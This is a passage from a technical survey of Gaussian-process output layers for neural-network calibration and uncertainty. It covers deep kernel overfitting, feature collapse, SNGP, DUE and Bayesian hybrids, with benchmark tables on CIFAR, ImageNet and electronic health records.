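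On nine tabular datasets with about 11,000 to 4 million training examples, this method was well calibrated without any correction afterwards. Its accuracy mostly fell between those of variational GP classification and regression on the raw labels, and it trained far faster than the variational method. The constant ε has to be chosen carefully, because a larger ε brings the targets closer together, which raises the marginal likelihood without improving the classification. Milios and colleagues therefore chose ε by the log loss on the training data. Their method also gave a narrower spread of probabilities than variational GP classification, although both had calibrated means. At least one of the two spreads must be wrong, but a calibration test can't show which.

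### Dropping the outer kernel

Stephenson (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian process inference via neural feature maps*, combines these regression targets with a simpler deep kernel. Instead of feeding features into an RBF kernel, it multiplies them directly:

k(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′)

With p features, the kernel matrix has rank at most p, so an algebraic identity can replace the n × n inversion with a p × p one. Computing time then grows linearly with n, and the posterior for the given features is exact, with no inducing points. Stephenson used 64 features for tabular data.

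On a 26-class dataset of distorted printed capital letters, the GP classifier with learned features had an error rate of 2.7%, against 14.4% for a variational GP without them. The variational GP did better on one of the other datasets, with 10.4% against 12.2%. Training on images took about three minutes. The error rate was 0.8% on MNIST and 28.9% on CIFAR-10, where the original deep kernel learning had reached 23.0%. After temperature scaling, the ECE was still 0.045 on MNIST and 0.051 on CIFAR-10. The miscalibration on MNIST must be mostly underconfidence, because with 99.2% of the answers correct, overconfidence could account for at most 0.008 of the ECE.

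With the simpler kernel, the variance also no longer returns automatically to its prior value. A GP with this kernel is a linear model with p random weights, and thousands of examples can determine all of them precisely. An unfamiliar input then gets a large variance only if its feature vector is unusually long or points in a direction that the training data rarely covered.

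## Why can a Gaussian-process layer still be overconfident, and what repairs it?

The network weights in a deep kernel are kernel hyperparameters, and training chooses all of them by maximising the marginal likelihood or the ELBO. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021) shows why the complexity penalty in this objective does not prevent overfitting by itself when a kernel has many hyperparameters. Early work on deep kernels assumed that it would, because a kernel flexible enough to memorise the training set should lose on the penalty what it gains in fit. Wilson and colleagues (2016), whom the 2021 paper quotes, wrote that a deep kernel's complexity "is automatically calibrated through the marginal likelihood", with no need for regularisation or cross-validation.

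### How the complexity penalty goes wrong

Their argument applies to GP regression with a learned prior variance a², which nearly every GP has. Write the kernel matrix plus noise as K + τ²I = a²C, so that C holds the correlations between the training points, plus the noise relative to a². Up to a constant, the log marginal likelihood of n observations y is

−yᵀC⁻¹y / (2a²) − (n/2) log a² − ½ log |C|

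Setting the derivative with respect to a² to zero gives a² = yᵀC⁻¹y / n. Substituting this into the first term, which measures the fit to the data, gives −n/2 for every kernel. Any difference between two fully trained kernels therefore comes from the other two terms, which form the complexity penalty. The main way to reduce that penalty is to shrink the determinant |C|. Without noise, the determinant is 1 when the points are uncorrelated, and it approaches 0 as any two of them become perfectly correlated.

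If two training points both have the target 1 and there is no noise, the log marginal likelihood at the best a² is −2.84 when the points are uncorrelated, −1.37 when their correlation is 0.9 and −0.19 when it is 0.99. It rises without limit as the correlation approaches 1, while the data-fit term stays at −1. If the targets are 1 and −1, a correlation of 0.9 lowers the log marginal likelihood to −4.31, so merging points with different targets doesn't help in this case. But with more points, a flexible network can correlate even those with different targets by placing them close together in the order of their targets. A large a² then lets the function vary enough between them to fit those targets. An ordinary RBF kernel can't rearrange the points like this because it has only a few settings.

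Ober and colleagues trained a deep kernel on 200 points from a one-dimensional curve. A plain RBF kernel gave a smooth fit, but the deep kernel gave a jagged one that swung wildly outside the range of the data. The deep kernel's correlations were close to 1 everywhere. An ordinary network of the same depth, trained on squared error for the same number of steps, also overfitted, but less. Different random starts gave the deep kernel very different curves, and the fits with weaker correlations had lower marginal likelihoods.

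They then used five standard regression datasets. The table gives the average test log likelihood, which is the logarithm of the density the model assigned to the true value, averaged over the test data. Higher is better, and large negative values indicate confident mistakes.

| Model | Boston | Energy | Kin40K | Power | Protein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP on raw inputs | −0.33 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.07 | −1.00 |
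| Network, full batch | −132.41 | −0.04 | 1.17 | 0.11 | −1.09 |
| Deep kernel, full batch | −67.55 | −2.63 | 1.33 | −0.02 | −1.86 |
| Network, mini-batches | −5.61 | 0.62 | 1.51 | 0.11 | −1.14 |
| Deep kernel, mini-batches | −1.12 | 1.22 | 1.73 | 0.16 | −1.29 |

When every step used the full training set, the deep kernel did worse than the ordinary network on three of the five datasets and worse than the plain GP on four. Mini-batches improved the deep kernel on all five, even though they gave a lower marginal likelihood (or ELBO) on four. Ober and colleagues conclude that deep kernels work in practice mainly because mini-batch noise keeps training from following the objective too closely.

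### Classification and the effect of batch size

The −n/2 result doesn't cover classification, but the KL term of the ELBO contains a similar log determinant over the inducing points. In a test on 5,000 MNIST digits with full-batch training, a deep kernel that started from a trained network overfitted significantly. A GP on the same network's frozen features had a worse training loss but slightly better test accuracy than either the deep kernel or the network alone.

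On CIFAR-10, Ober and colleagues started from a trained 18-layer ResNet and changed the batch size. All these models were 78% or 79% accurate:

| Model | Log loss, batches of 100 | Log loss, batches of 500 | ECE, batches of 100 | ECE, batches of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, trained further | 2.30 | 2.88 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| GP on frozen features | 1.14 | 1.07 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Deep kernel, trained jointly | 1.13 | 1.45 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

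With small batches, joint training was about as good as freezing the features, but with large batches it was clearly worse. The same change appeared with data augmentation. Both GP models still had much better log loss than the ordinary network, so the layer was useful despite its unhelpful training objective.

On UTKFace, a set of 23,708 face photographs labelled with age, doubling the batch size from 100 to 200 raised the deep kernel's ELBO from 1.03 to 1.43 per image and reduced its typical error from 0.38 to 0.34 standard deviations of age. But the test log likelihood fell from −4.7 to −10.4. The predicted ages improved while the stated uncertainty became much too small. These figures are averages of three runs, which varied a good deal.

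### Sampling the network's weights as well

A deep kernel still has a single value for each network weight, and the fully Bayesian remedy is to sample the weights too. Ober and colleagues did this for the 200-point curve by running HMC over the weights and kernel settings, using the marginal likelihood in place of the usual likelihood. The jagged fit disappeared, and the uncertainty outside the data became wider than the plain RBF kernel's.

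HMC required too much computation for the image datasets, so the experiments on them used SGLD. On UTKFace, sampling raised the deep kernel's log likelihood from −4.7 to 0.42 and lowered its error from 0.38 to 0.16. An ordinary network sampled in the same way reached a log likelihood of 0.39 and the same error, so nearly all of the gain came from sampling rather than the GP layer. On CIFAR-10, the sampled deep kernel had a log loss of 1.11 and an ECE of 0.13, compared with 1.89 and 0.18 for the sampled network. Most of that difference came from the GP layer, since the deep kernel already had a log loss of 1.13 and an ECE of 0.15 without sampling.

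In a later thesis, *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models*, Ober (2022) concludes that it seems better to treat as many parameters as possible in a fully Bayesian way. The results on the toy problem and UTKFace support this. The CIFAR-10 results support it less, because a GP on frozen features, trained with large batches, had a log loss of 1.07 and the same ECE of 0.13 without sampling the network.

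### Feature collapse

Overfitting is one cause of overconfidence. Another is that the GP layer receives only the network's features, so it can't distinguish two inputs that the network maps to the same features. Suppose each input consists of two measurements, x₁ and x₂. In the training data, x₁ is near −2 for one class and near 2 for the other, and x₂ is always near 0. The network can classify every example from x₁ alone, so it may learn the feature g(x) = x₁ and discard x₂.

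A new input (2, 50) is unlike anything in the training set, but the network keeps only the first measurement, so the input's feature is 2, the same as a typical member of the second class. If the GP's logit there has mean 3 and variance 0.2, the predicted probability is 0.95. If the network had kept both measurements, the input would have been 50 units from the nearest example. With an RBF kernel, the logit's mean would then have returned to zero, and the probability would have been 0.5.

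*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) shows this happening in a network trained to separate two clusters of points in the plane. The network mapped a grid of unrelated points onto a single line, and it mapped one marked point, which was far from both clusters in the plane, to the same place as one of the classes.

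They also link the collapse to the training objective. Their proposition is that a deep kernel's marginal likelihood can grow without limit if the network can place data points arbitrarily close together. The two-point calculation with equal targets is the simplest case. Their informal proof lets the noise go to zero and relies on the −n/2 result of Ober and colleagues. The proof covers only training points, so it doesn't show that the network will map unfamiliar inputs close to familiar ones. That outcome is plausible, though, because a network that pulls training points together has to ignore some of the differences between inputs. The GP objective can't be the only cause, because ordinary training on the log loss also lets a network discard information that doesn't help predict the label.

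### Distance awareness and spectral normalisation

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, define distance awareness, the property that collapse destroys. A classifier is distance-aware if some measure of its uncertainty rises steadily with an input's distance from the training data. They justify this property with a worst-case argument, which assumes that nothing constrains the true label outside the region the training data cover. With two classes, a forecast p then has a Brier score of (1 − p)² or p², depending on the label, and the worse of the two is smallest at p = ½. The safest classifier therefore uses what it has learned near the data and moves towards equal probabilities elsewhere. This is deliberately pessimistic, because some labels can be better guesses than others even for unfamiliar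 inputs. A pickup truck may belong to none of a classifier's known classes, but "truck" is still a better guess than "frog".

An ordinary output layer does almost the opposite. Its logits grow as the features move away from the decision boundary, so it can be most confident about inputs far from any training example. A GP layer with an RBF kernel corrects this in feature space. The feature extractor h must then preserve distance, at least roughly:

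L₁ × d(x, x′) ≤ |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ L₂ × d(x, x′)

where d is a distance between inputs and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. Mathematicians call such a function bi-Lipschitz. The lower bound rules out collapse, and the upper bound stops tiny changes to the input from causing large jumps in the features.

Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, each of which outputs its input x plus a learned correction r(x). If r changes by at most α times as much as its input, with α below 1, each block multiplies the distance between any two inputs by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α, so different inputs can't produce the same output. Spectral normalisation limits α by limiting the largest singular value of each weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector.

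The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With α = 0.5 and ten blocks, the features of two inputs may lie anywhere from 0.001 to 58 times as far apart as the inputs. The guarantee also no longer applies once α can exceed 1, and real networks tend to need a looser limit than that. On CIFAR-10, van Amersfoort and colleagues used a limit of 3, the lowest that didn't noticeably reduce accuracy. Spectral normalisation is therefore better understood as restraining how much a network distorts distances than as proving that it preserves them.

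### SNGP step by step

The method that Liu and colleagues built on these ideas is the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, or SNGP. It works as follows:

1. After each gradient step, estimate the largest singular value λ of every hidden weight matrix. If λ exceeds the chosen limit c, multiply the matrix by c/λ.
2. Convert the network's features h(x) into D = 1,024 random Fourier features, φ(x) = √(2/D) cos(b − Wh(x)). The entries of W are standard Gaussian numbers and those of b are uniform between 0 and 2π. Both stay fixed after the initial draw.
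3. For each class, compute the logit φ(x) · β. Train β and the hidden layers together on the ordinary log loss, with a penalty on large β.
4. During the last pass through the data, build the Laplace covariance Σ of β from Σ⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ, where the sum runs over the training examples.
5. For a new input, compute the variance v = φᵀΣφ, divide the logits by √(1 + πv/8) and apply the softmax.

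The second step works because the product φ(x) · φ(x′) approximates an RBF kernel. Averaging each pair of cosines over b gives cos(w · (h − h′)), where w is a row of W, and averaging that over Gaussian w gives exp(−|h − h′|²/2). The GP thus becomes a linear model with 1,024 random weights, and computing their covariance takes one small matrix inversion.

The last step uses the mean-field approximation, a softmax version of the two-class formula for averaging a sigmoid. A variance of 7.6 halves the logits, as a temperature of 2 would, but the variance differs from input to input. The first version of SNGP averaged ten samples of the logits instead. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) found in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that the two approaches performed similarly.

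SNGP avoids the problem that Ober and colleagues identified because it trains the network on the log loss, which contains no determinant that training could shrink. It calculates the GP's variance at the end of training. In the 2020 tests on CIFAR-10, SNGP took 6.3 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 3.9 for an ordinary network and 38.1 for an ensemble of ten.

### Which part of SNGP does the work?

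The 2022 study tested each component separately on a 28-layer Wide ResNet. The results below are for clean and corrupted CIFAR-100 test images. "Detection" is the probability that the network is less confident about a random photograph of a house number than about a random CIFAR-100 image.

| Method | Accuracy | Log loss | ECE | ECE, corrupted | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80.4% | 0.941 | 0.107 | 0.258 | 79.9% |
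| Spectral normalisation only | 80.5% | 0.951 | 0.111 | 0.268 | 79.8% |
| GP layer only | 80.3% | 0.767 | 0.034 | 0.059 | 83.5% |
| SNGP | 80.3% | 0.761 | 0.030 | 0.060 | 84.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 80.2% | 0.762 | 0.031 | 0.136 | 80.0% |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 82.5% | 0.674 | 0.041 | 0.146 | 81.2% |

SNGP was better calibrated than the ensemble, especially on corrupted images, and better at detection. The ensemble was more accurate and had a lower log loss on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble also had a lower ECE, 0.011 against 0.017. On ImageNet, SNGP had an accuracy of 76.1% and an ECE of 0.013, while the ensemble had 77.9% and 0.017.

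In the 2022 rerun, the GP layer accounts for almost all of SNGP's advantage on images. Removing spectral normalisation left the ECE on CIFAR-10 at 0.017 and raised it from 0.099 to 0.100 on corrupted images. In the 2020 results, removing it raised the ECE from 0.018 to 0.029 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.090 to 0.175 on corrupted images. The newer figures suggest that feature collapse is a smaller problem in this ResNet than the toy examples imply, or that spectral normalisation doesn't do much to prevent it.

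Some of the improvement in ECE may also come simply from tuning the overall size of the GP's variance. Liu and colleagues tuned it on held-out data, and they note that it acts much like the temperature in temperature scaling. They didn't compare SNGP with a temperature-scaled network, which would have shown how much the input-dependent part of the variance adds.

### DUE and the case for inducing points

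SNGP's random features have the same weakness as Stephenson's simpler kernel. Enough data can determine all 1,024 weights, and the variance then shrinks even where there are no data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues demonstrated this on a one-dimensional curve with a gap in the training inputs. SNGP's uncertainty in the gap was high with 1,000 training points, but with a million it was nearly as low as beside the data.

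DUE (Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation) keeps SNGP's residual blocks and spectral normalisation but uses an inducing-point GP. Its uncertainty in the gap was similar for both sizes of dataset. Training starts by passing 1,000 random training examples through the network. A clustering algorithm groups their features, the cluster centres become the initial inducing points, and the average distance between features sets the initial length scale. Training then proceeds as for other deep kernels with inducing points, but with spectral normalisation at every step. DUE also limits how much the batch-normalisation layers can stretch distances. SNGP does not constrain these layers, which can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12 in trained ResNets.

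Ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10, and a pass through the data took only about 4% longer than for an ordinary network. Van Amersfoort and colleagues obtained these results with the same Wide ResNet design:

| Method | Accuracy | Detection of house numbers | Relative running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.2% | 93.2% | 1 |
| SNGP | 96.0% | 94.0% | 1 |
| DUE | 95.6% | 95.8% | 1 |
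| Deep ensemble of five | 96.6% | 96.7% | 5 |

DUE's ECE was 0.018, the same as SNGP's in the 2020 study. DUE's lead in detection is uncertain, because SNGP reached 96.0% in the 2022 study, while an ensemble of ten reached 94.7%. The two groups used different measures of uncertainty and separate training runs, so differences of one or two points between their results probably mean little.

A larger improvement is harder to attribute to the normalisation constraint alone. SV-DKL detected house numbers 49.8% of the time without the constraint, no better than chance, and 95.9% of the time with it. But the unconstrained model also used a different architecture, VGG-19, which is older and has no residual connections.

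DUE did well in a medical test that depended on its uncertainty estimates. The task was to predict how much each infant in a dataset of about 750 would benefit from a treatment, and to refer the most uncertain 10% to an expert. Choosing referrals by DUE's uncertainty instead of at random cut the error on the remaining cases from 0.91 to 0.48. For an ensemble of five networks, the error fell from 1.14 to 0.76.

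In 2022, Liu and colleagues responded to the criticism of random features with a toy regression of their own. Their random features followed an exact GP closely, apart from some ripples, whereas the mean of an inducing-point GP did not return to zero away from the data. Liu and colleagues don't claim that random features are better in general. Their experiment doesn't resolve the original objection, because it doesn't vary the amount of training data.

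### Meaningful distance or pixel distance?

The argument depends on which distance the network preserves. Spectral normalisation applies the same limits in every direction, whether or not a change is trivial. In 2020, Liu and colleagues argued that the two bounds usually lead a network to preserve meaningful distance, because the upper bound makes it insensitive to trivial pixel changes and the lower one keeps it sensitive to real differences. But the bounds can treat a trivial change and a real difference almost identically. Raising every pixel of a 28 × 28 digit by 0.1 moves the image a distance of √(784 × 0.01) = 2.80. Erasing eight white pixels, which could turn a 7 into a 1, moves it √8 = 2.83.

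The 2022 paper concedes much of this, calling strict preservation of distance "both impossible and likely undesirable" because a network has to discard information to generalise and usually has fewer features than pixels. It offers a weaker result. If meaningful distance is a finite distortion of surface distance, then bounds on one imply looser bounds on the other. These bounds rule out complete collapse but guarantee little more, because they loosen as the distortion grows. For example, if adding "not" to a sentence changes its meaning 100 times as much as its surface form, the lower bound there is 100 times weaker.

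Tests on unfamiliar images suggest that SNGP helps more when the images look different from the training data than when they only belong to different classes. For a network trained on CIFAR-100 photographs, SNGP improved the detection of house numbers, which look quite unlike those photographs, by 4.7 percentage points. It improved the detection of CIFAR-10 images, which have the same photographic style but different classes, only from 79.5% to 79.8%. A deep ensemble reached 81.4% on this harder task.

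Data augmentation can supply some of the missing knowledge by showing the network which changes to an image leave its label intact. AugMix, for example, trains the network on mixtures of altered images. Adding it to SNGP cut ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 0.099 to 0.026. The GP layer with AugMix but no spectral normalisation did almost as well, at 0.028. This is an easy test for augmentation because the corruptions resemble the alterations used in training.

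The best evidence for spectral normalisation comes from text rather than images. Liu and colleagues trained BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise requests for 150 services and to detect requests for anything else. Detection rose from 89.7% to 94.1% with the GP layer and to 96.9% with full SNGP, slightly above the ensemble's 96.4%. Adding spectral normalisation to the GP layer cut the ECE from 0.075 to 0.014. BERT had already learned which sentences are similar during pretraining, so distances between its internal representations are probably more meaningful than distances between pixels.

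### Detection without calibration

A model can recognise unfamiliar inputs and still be poorly calibrated on them. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) evaluated single-pass methods of this kind under gradually increasing distribution shift and extended them to labelling every pixel of an image. The methods detected unfamiliar inputs well, but their poor calibration under shift made them much less practical.

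The SNGP results are more favourable, since its ECE on corrupted CIFAR-100 images was less than half the ensemble's. On CIFAR-10, however, corruption raised SNGP's ECE from 0.017 to 0.099, no better than Monte Carlo dropout and slightly worse than the ensemble's 0.092. Detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only that they get larger variances than familiar ones, so multiplying every variance by the same constant doesn't affect it. Calibration also requires the variances to be the right size. SNGP sets that size on held-out data resembling the training set, and nothing in the method ensures that it still suits noisy or blurred images.

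## What is gained by combining random weights with a Gaussian-process output layer?

A GP output layer measures how far an input's features lie from the training features, but it treats the features as fixed. If the data are consistent with several sets of features, training still settles on one, and the GP layer can't account for uncertainty about which set is right. Fortuin, Collier and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness*, note this limitation in SNGP, which captures uncertainty about the function on top of the features but not about the network's own weights. Giving the lower weights a distribution too is meant to capture this missing uncertainty.

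The two-measurement example of feature collapse shows how this can help. In the training data x₂ is always near 0, so the data hardly constrain its weight w in the network. Suppose the feature is x₁ + wx₂, and w keeps its prior, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The familiar input (2, 0) has the feature 2 whatever w is, so its probability stays at 0.95. The unfamiliar input (2, 50) has the feature 2 + 50w, which has a standard deviation of 5. This feature falls within one unit of the second class in about 16% of draws and within one unit of the first in about 12%. In the rest it is further from both, and the GP's probability is about 0.5. The average probability is about 0.52, whereas a network that ignores x₂ gives 0.95.

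This works only if unused weights stay random. A Gaussian variational posterior leaves them at the prior, because moving them would raise the KL term without improving the fit. Dropout and deep ensembles don't keep them random, because their training leaves unused weights near zero. The mechanism behind this benefit also sharply reduced HMC's accuracy on corrupted images. Random features make predictions on unusual inputs uncertain even when the network could have classified those inputs correctly.

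### The joint model

Let w be the network's weights, u the function values at the inducing points, and f the logit at a new input x. The prediction averages over both unknowns:

p(f | x, D) ≈ ∫∫ p(f | x, w, u) q(u) q(w) du dw
p(y = 1 | x, D) = ∫ sigmoid(f) p(f | x, D) df

For a fixed w, the integral over u has an exact answer, the usual GP mean m(w) and variance v(w) at the features that w produces. The integral over w has none, so the program draws several settings of w and averages. The variance of the logit splits into two parts:

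Var(f) = E[v(w)] + Var[m(w)]

The first part of the predictive variance is the GP's own variance, averaged over feature extractors. The second is the variance of the GP's mean across feature extractors, which is zero in an ordinary deep kernel because it uses only one extractor. If two equally probable extractors give means of 3 and 0 and variances of 0.2 and 1, the total variance is 0.6 + 2.25 = 2.85.

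Training maximises a single ELBO:

E_q[log p(y | f)] − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)) − KL(q(u) ‖ p(u))

Each training step draws w and u, passes a mini-batch through the network and the GP layer, and backpropagates the gradient through both. A deep kernel lacks the middle term, which penalises the network for moving away from its prior, so that it can no longer rearrange the training points without penalty. The fully Bayesian deep kernel of Ober and colleagues had the same aim but sampled the weights.

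The objective treats the weights w and the inducing values u as independent, which is awkward because the inducing points are fixed in feature space while each draw of w changes the features. The same distribution q(u) has to suit every draw, and this probably pushes training towards weights that barely vary.

A deep GP instead makes the features random by replacing the network with a stack of GPs. *Emulation strategies for Bayesian inference of regional left ventricle material parameters* (2026) names these probabilistic intermediate features as the advantage of deep GPs over deep kernel learning. Zhao and colleagues show that their fast GP layer can also be stacked, and the result is again a Bayesian neural network with fixed activation functions.

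### Predicting disease from health records

*Deep Bayesian Gaussian processes for uncertainty estimation in electronic health records* (Li, Rao and colleagues, 2021) tested the joint model on British general-practice records linked to hospital data. The task was to predict whether a patient would receive a first diagnosis of heart failure, diabetes or depression within six months. The three datasets had 788,880, 913,799 and 1,453,012 patients, of whom 8.3%, 11.3% and 16% were positive cases.

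The feature extractor was BEHRT, a small transformer that treats a medical history as a text, with diagnoses and drugs as words and visits as sentences. Li and colleagues first trained it to fill in masked entries in a larger set of records. They then treated only its embeddings, the input vectors that represent each diagnosis, drug and age, as random. They trained these with Bayes by Backprop and added a GP output layer with an RBF kernel and 40 inducing points. Each patient's prediction came from 30 draws, and doubling the number made no material difference.

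The combined model was compared with five others. Two had a GP on a network with fixed weights, and one of these used the same grid-based GP as the combined model. The other three had an ordinary linear output layer and random weights in the embeddings, the output layer or both. These comparisons nearly isolate the effect of each part, although the GP models used 24 features and the linear ones used 150.

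The next table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random positive patient gets a higher predicted risk than a random negative one. It also gives average precision (AP), the share of flagged patients who are positive, averaged over thresholds.

| Model | Heart failure AUROC | Heart failure AP | Diabetes AUROC | Diabetes AP | Depression AUROC | Depression AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
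| Random embeddings and GP | 0.941 | 0.625 | 0.834 | 0.533 | 0.776 | 0.416 |
| Grid-based GP only | 0.945 | 0.649 | 0.837 | 0.538 | 0.782 | 0.433 |
| Random embeddings only | 0.942 | 0.631 | 0.830 | 0.529 | 0.774 | 0.409 |

The GP on fixed embeddings did better than the combined model in every column. The differences are small, and Li and colleagues fairly call the models comparable, but any benefit of the random embeddings must be in the uncertainty estimates.

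They first looked for a benefit in the confident predictions, keeping only those above a chosen confidence and measuring accuracy as that threshold rose. The combined model did relatively poorly at low thresholds and best at high ones, which they take as a sign that it avoids confident mistakes. But this test rewards any model that lowers its confidence. For example, halving all of a model's logits leaves only the predictions that were previously above 0.988 still above 0.9. Accuracy above the 0.9 threshold goes up, although the model has no new information about the patients.

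Li and colleagues also plotted a calibration curve for each sampled network, with a 95% interval around the mean curve. In the heart-failure task, the networks with linear outputs had narrow intervals for almost all positive predictions, while the combined model had wide ones. The combined model therefore met the first of their two criteria, that a model should be less certain about the rarer class. They interpret the wide interval as a sign of too few positive cases, but the training data included about 46,000 patients with heart failure. The test also can't show how wide the interval should be.

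The evidence on calibration is mixed. At high predicted risks, the combined model's mean curve was generally closer to the diagonal than the other models' curves, but Li and colleagues concede that it overestimated the risk of all three diseases. The main text gives no ECE, so the size of the overestimate is hard to judge. They argue against relying on the log score because it tests the mean probability more than the spread. That objection is fair, but doctors also need the mean to be accurate.

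Their second criterion was that wrong predictions should have a larger spread than right ones. The GPs on fixed embeddings failed this test. Their spread was about the same for both, or even larger for the right predictions. Adding random embeddings corrected the pattern, which is the clearest gain in the study. For the models that passed, Li and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the spreads of wrong and right predictions, where a larger value means better separation:

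| Model | Heart failure, positive | Heart failure, negative | Diabetes, positive | Diabetes, negative | Depression, positive | Depression, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random embeddings and GP | 0.330 | 0.867 | 0.105 | 0.146 | 0.009 | 0.279 |
| Random embeddings only | 0.298 | 0.995 | 0.585 | 0.286 | 0.009 | 0.250 |
| Random embeddings and output | 0.360 | 0.224 | 0.427 | 0.311 | 0.009 | 0.158 |

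"Positive" and "negative" refer to the model's prediction. The combined model is the outright best in only one of the six columns, and for diabetes it is clearly the worst. Li and colleagues claim that it identifies misclassifications better than both GPs and Bayesian networks, but the results support this only for GPs.

The criterion is also easier to meet than it looks, because a model would probably meet it even if the logit had the same standard deviation for every patient. The standard deviation of a probability is roughly p(1 − p) times that of the logit. If the logit's standard deviation is 0.3, the probability's standard deviation is 0.075 at p = 0.5 and 0.006 at p = 0.02. Wrong predictions tend to lie nearer to 0.5, so they would tend to have larger standard deviations.

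Li and colleagues ended each patient's history just before the diagnosis if the patient developed the disease, and at a random point otherwise. The 8.3% of positive cases is therefore not the rate at which patients develop heart failure in six months, so even a model that was perfectly calibrated on these data would need adjusting before a doctor could read its output as a six-month risk.

Random embeddings provided a measure of uncertainty for each diagnosis and drug, which a GP layer can't. Li and colleagues listed the ten codes with the narrowest distributions for each disease, and two clinicians helped to check them. Of the 30 codes, 28 were known to be linked to the disease, such as those for diuretics and heart attacks in the heart failure list. One of the exceptions was torticollis, a twisted neck. The top entry for diabetes was "drugs used in diabetes", which suggests that some patients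 had the disease before their supposed first diagnosis.

### Does the GP add anything to dropout?

Experiments with image classifiers show the contribution of each part more directly. In *Calibrating Deep Convolutional Gaussian Processes*, Tran, Bonilla and colleagues (2018) first tested three existing GP models on CIFAR-100. SV-DKL and a convolutional GP with no neural network were overconfident, while GPDNN, which puts an inducing-point GP on top of a convolutional network, was underconfident.

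Their own model combines a random-feature GP with Monte Carlo dropout. It multiplies the convolutional features by a matrix of random Gaussian numbers, sets negative values to zero and feeds the result to a linear output layer. With a Gaussian prior on the output weights, this approximates a GP with an arc-cosine kernel. The model applies dropout at a rate of 0.5 to the convolutional filters and the output weights, in both training and prediction. The training objective is the joint ELBO, with dropout distributions as the approximate posterior q.

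This model was far better calibrated than the three older hybrids. Its ECE was 0.050 on CIFAR-100 with a very deep ResNet and 0.012 on CIFAR-10 with a shallow network. But an ordinary convolutional network with Monte Carlo dropout did about as well, and adding the GP improved error and log loss only slightly, and only in some settings. Most of the improvement over the older hybrids therefore seems to come from dropout. Tran and colleagues conclude that GPs cannot correct the miscalibration of convolutional networks.

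The result was similar for unfamiliar inputs. When networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on letters, the hybrid's predictions were about as uncertain as the plain dropout network's, and both were more uncertain than those of a network recalibrated after training.

Random weights and a Gaussian-process output layer don't always train well together. When Tran and colleagues added dropout to GPDNN, the combination matched their own model on CIFAR-10 with the shallow network, where both had an error of 17.2%. With the deep ResNet on CIFAR-100, GPDNN with dropout had an error of 82.0% and an ECE of 0.527, so training had evidently failed. In their own model, they fixed the kernel's settings because learning them together with the random matrix was unstable.

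### Crossing the GP layer with dropout and ensembles

SNGP allows a cleaner comparison because Liu and colleagues (2022) trained the same Wide ResNet with and without each part. The figures below are ECEs. The GP rows leave out spectral normalisation, which made little difference here.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.029 | 0.153 | 0.107 | 0.258 |
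| GP layer | 0.017 | 0.100 | 0.034 | 0.059 |
| Dropout | 0.013 | 0.099 | 0.031 | 0.136 |
| GP layer and dropout | 0.009 | 0.048 | 0.126 | 0.116 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.011 | 0.092 | 0.041 | 0.146 |
| GP layer and ensemble | 0.009 | 0.041 | 0.030 | 0.065 |

The strongest evidence for combining the GP layer with dropout comes from CIFAR-10. On its corrupted images, each method alone cuts the ECE by about a third, and together they cut it by more than two thirds. This would be expected if both methods lower the network's confidence and the network is still overconfident when only one is used.

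On clean CIFAR-100 images, the GP layer and dropout each worked well alone, but together they gave a higher ECE than the ordinary network. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' statement that ensembling SNGP, by dropout or with separate networks, improved every measure. Accuracy hardly changed, so the confidence must have changed, and it most likely fell too far because each part alone already lowers it by about the right amount. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the GP layer alone was better calibrated than when combined with either dropout or an ensemble of separate networks. The ensemble mainly raised accuracy, from 80.3% to 82.4% on clean images.

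Full SNGP ensembles show the same tension on other kinds of data. In the table, "requests" means recognising what service a user is asking for, and "bacteria" means identifying species from DNA sequences.

| Task | Log loss, SNGP | Log loss, ensemble | Log loss, SNGP ensemble | ECE, SNGP | ECE, ensemble | ECE, SNGP ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.761 | 0.674 | 0.635 | 0.030 | 0.041 | 0.028 |
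| ImageNet | 0.930 | 0.857 | 0.851 | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.039 |
| Requests | 1.218 | 1.062 | 0.918 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| Bacteria | 0.417 | 0.373 | 0.357 | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.049 |

The combination has the best log loss on all four tasks, but on ImageNet and the bacteria task its ECE is two to four times that of either part alone. Log loss is a proper score, so the combined probabilities are better overall. The higher ECE is probably due to underconfidence from averaging, as with the five combined IVON runs. Temperature scaling with T below 1, or a smaller GP variance chosen for the ensemble as a whole, might correct this with little computation. Liu and colleagues didn't report testing either.

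The combination also detected unfamiliar inputs slightly better than SNGP or the ensemble alone on two of these tasks. For requests outside the 150 known services, the rate was 97.3%, compared with 96.9% for SNGP and 96.4% for the ensemble. For unknown bacteria, it was 68.7%, compared with 67.2% for SNGP and 67.1% for the ensemble. These gains are small given that the combination requires training and running several networks instead of one.

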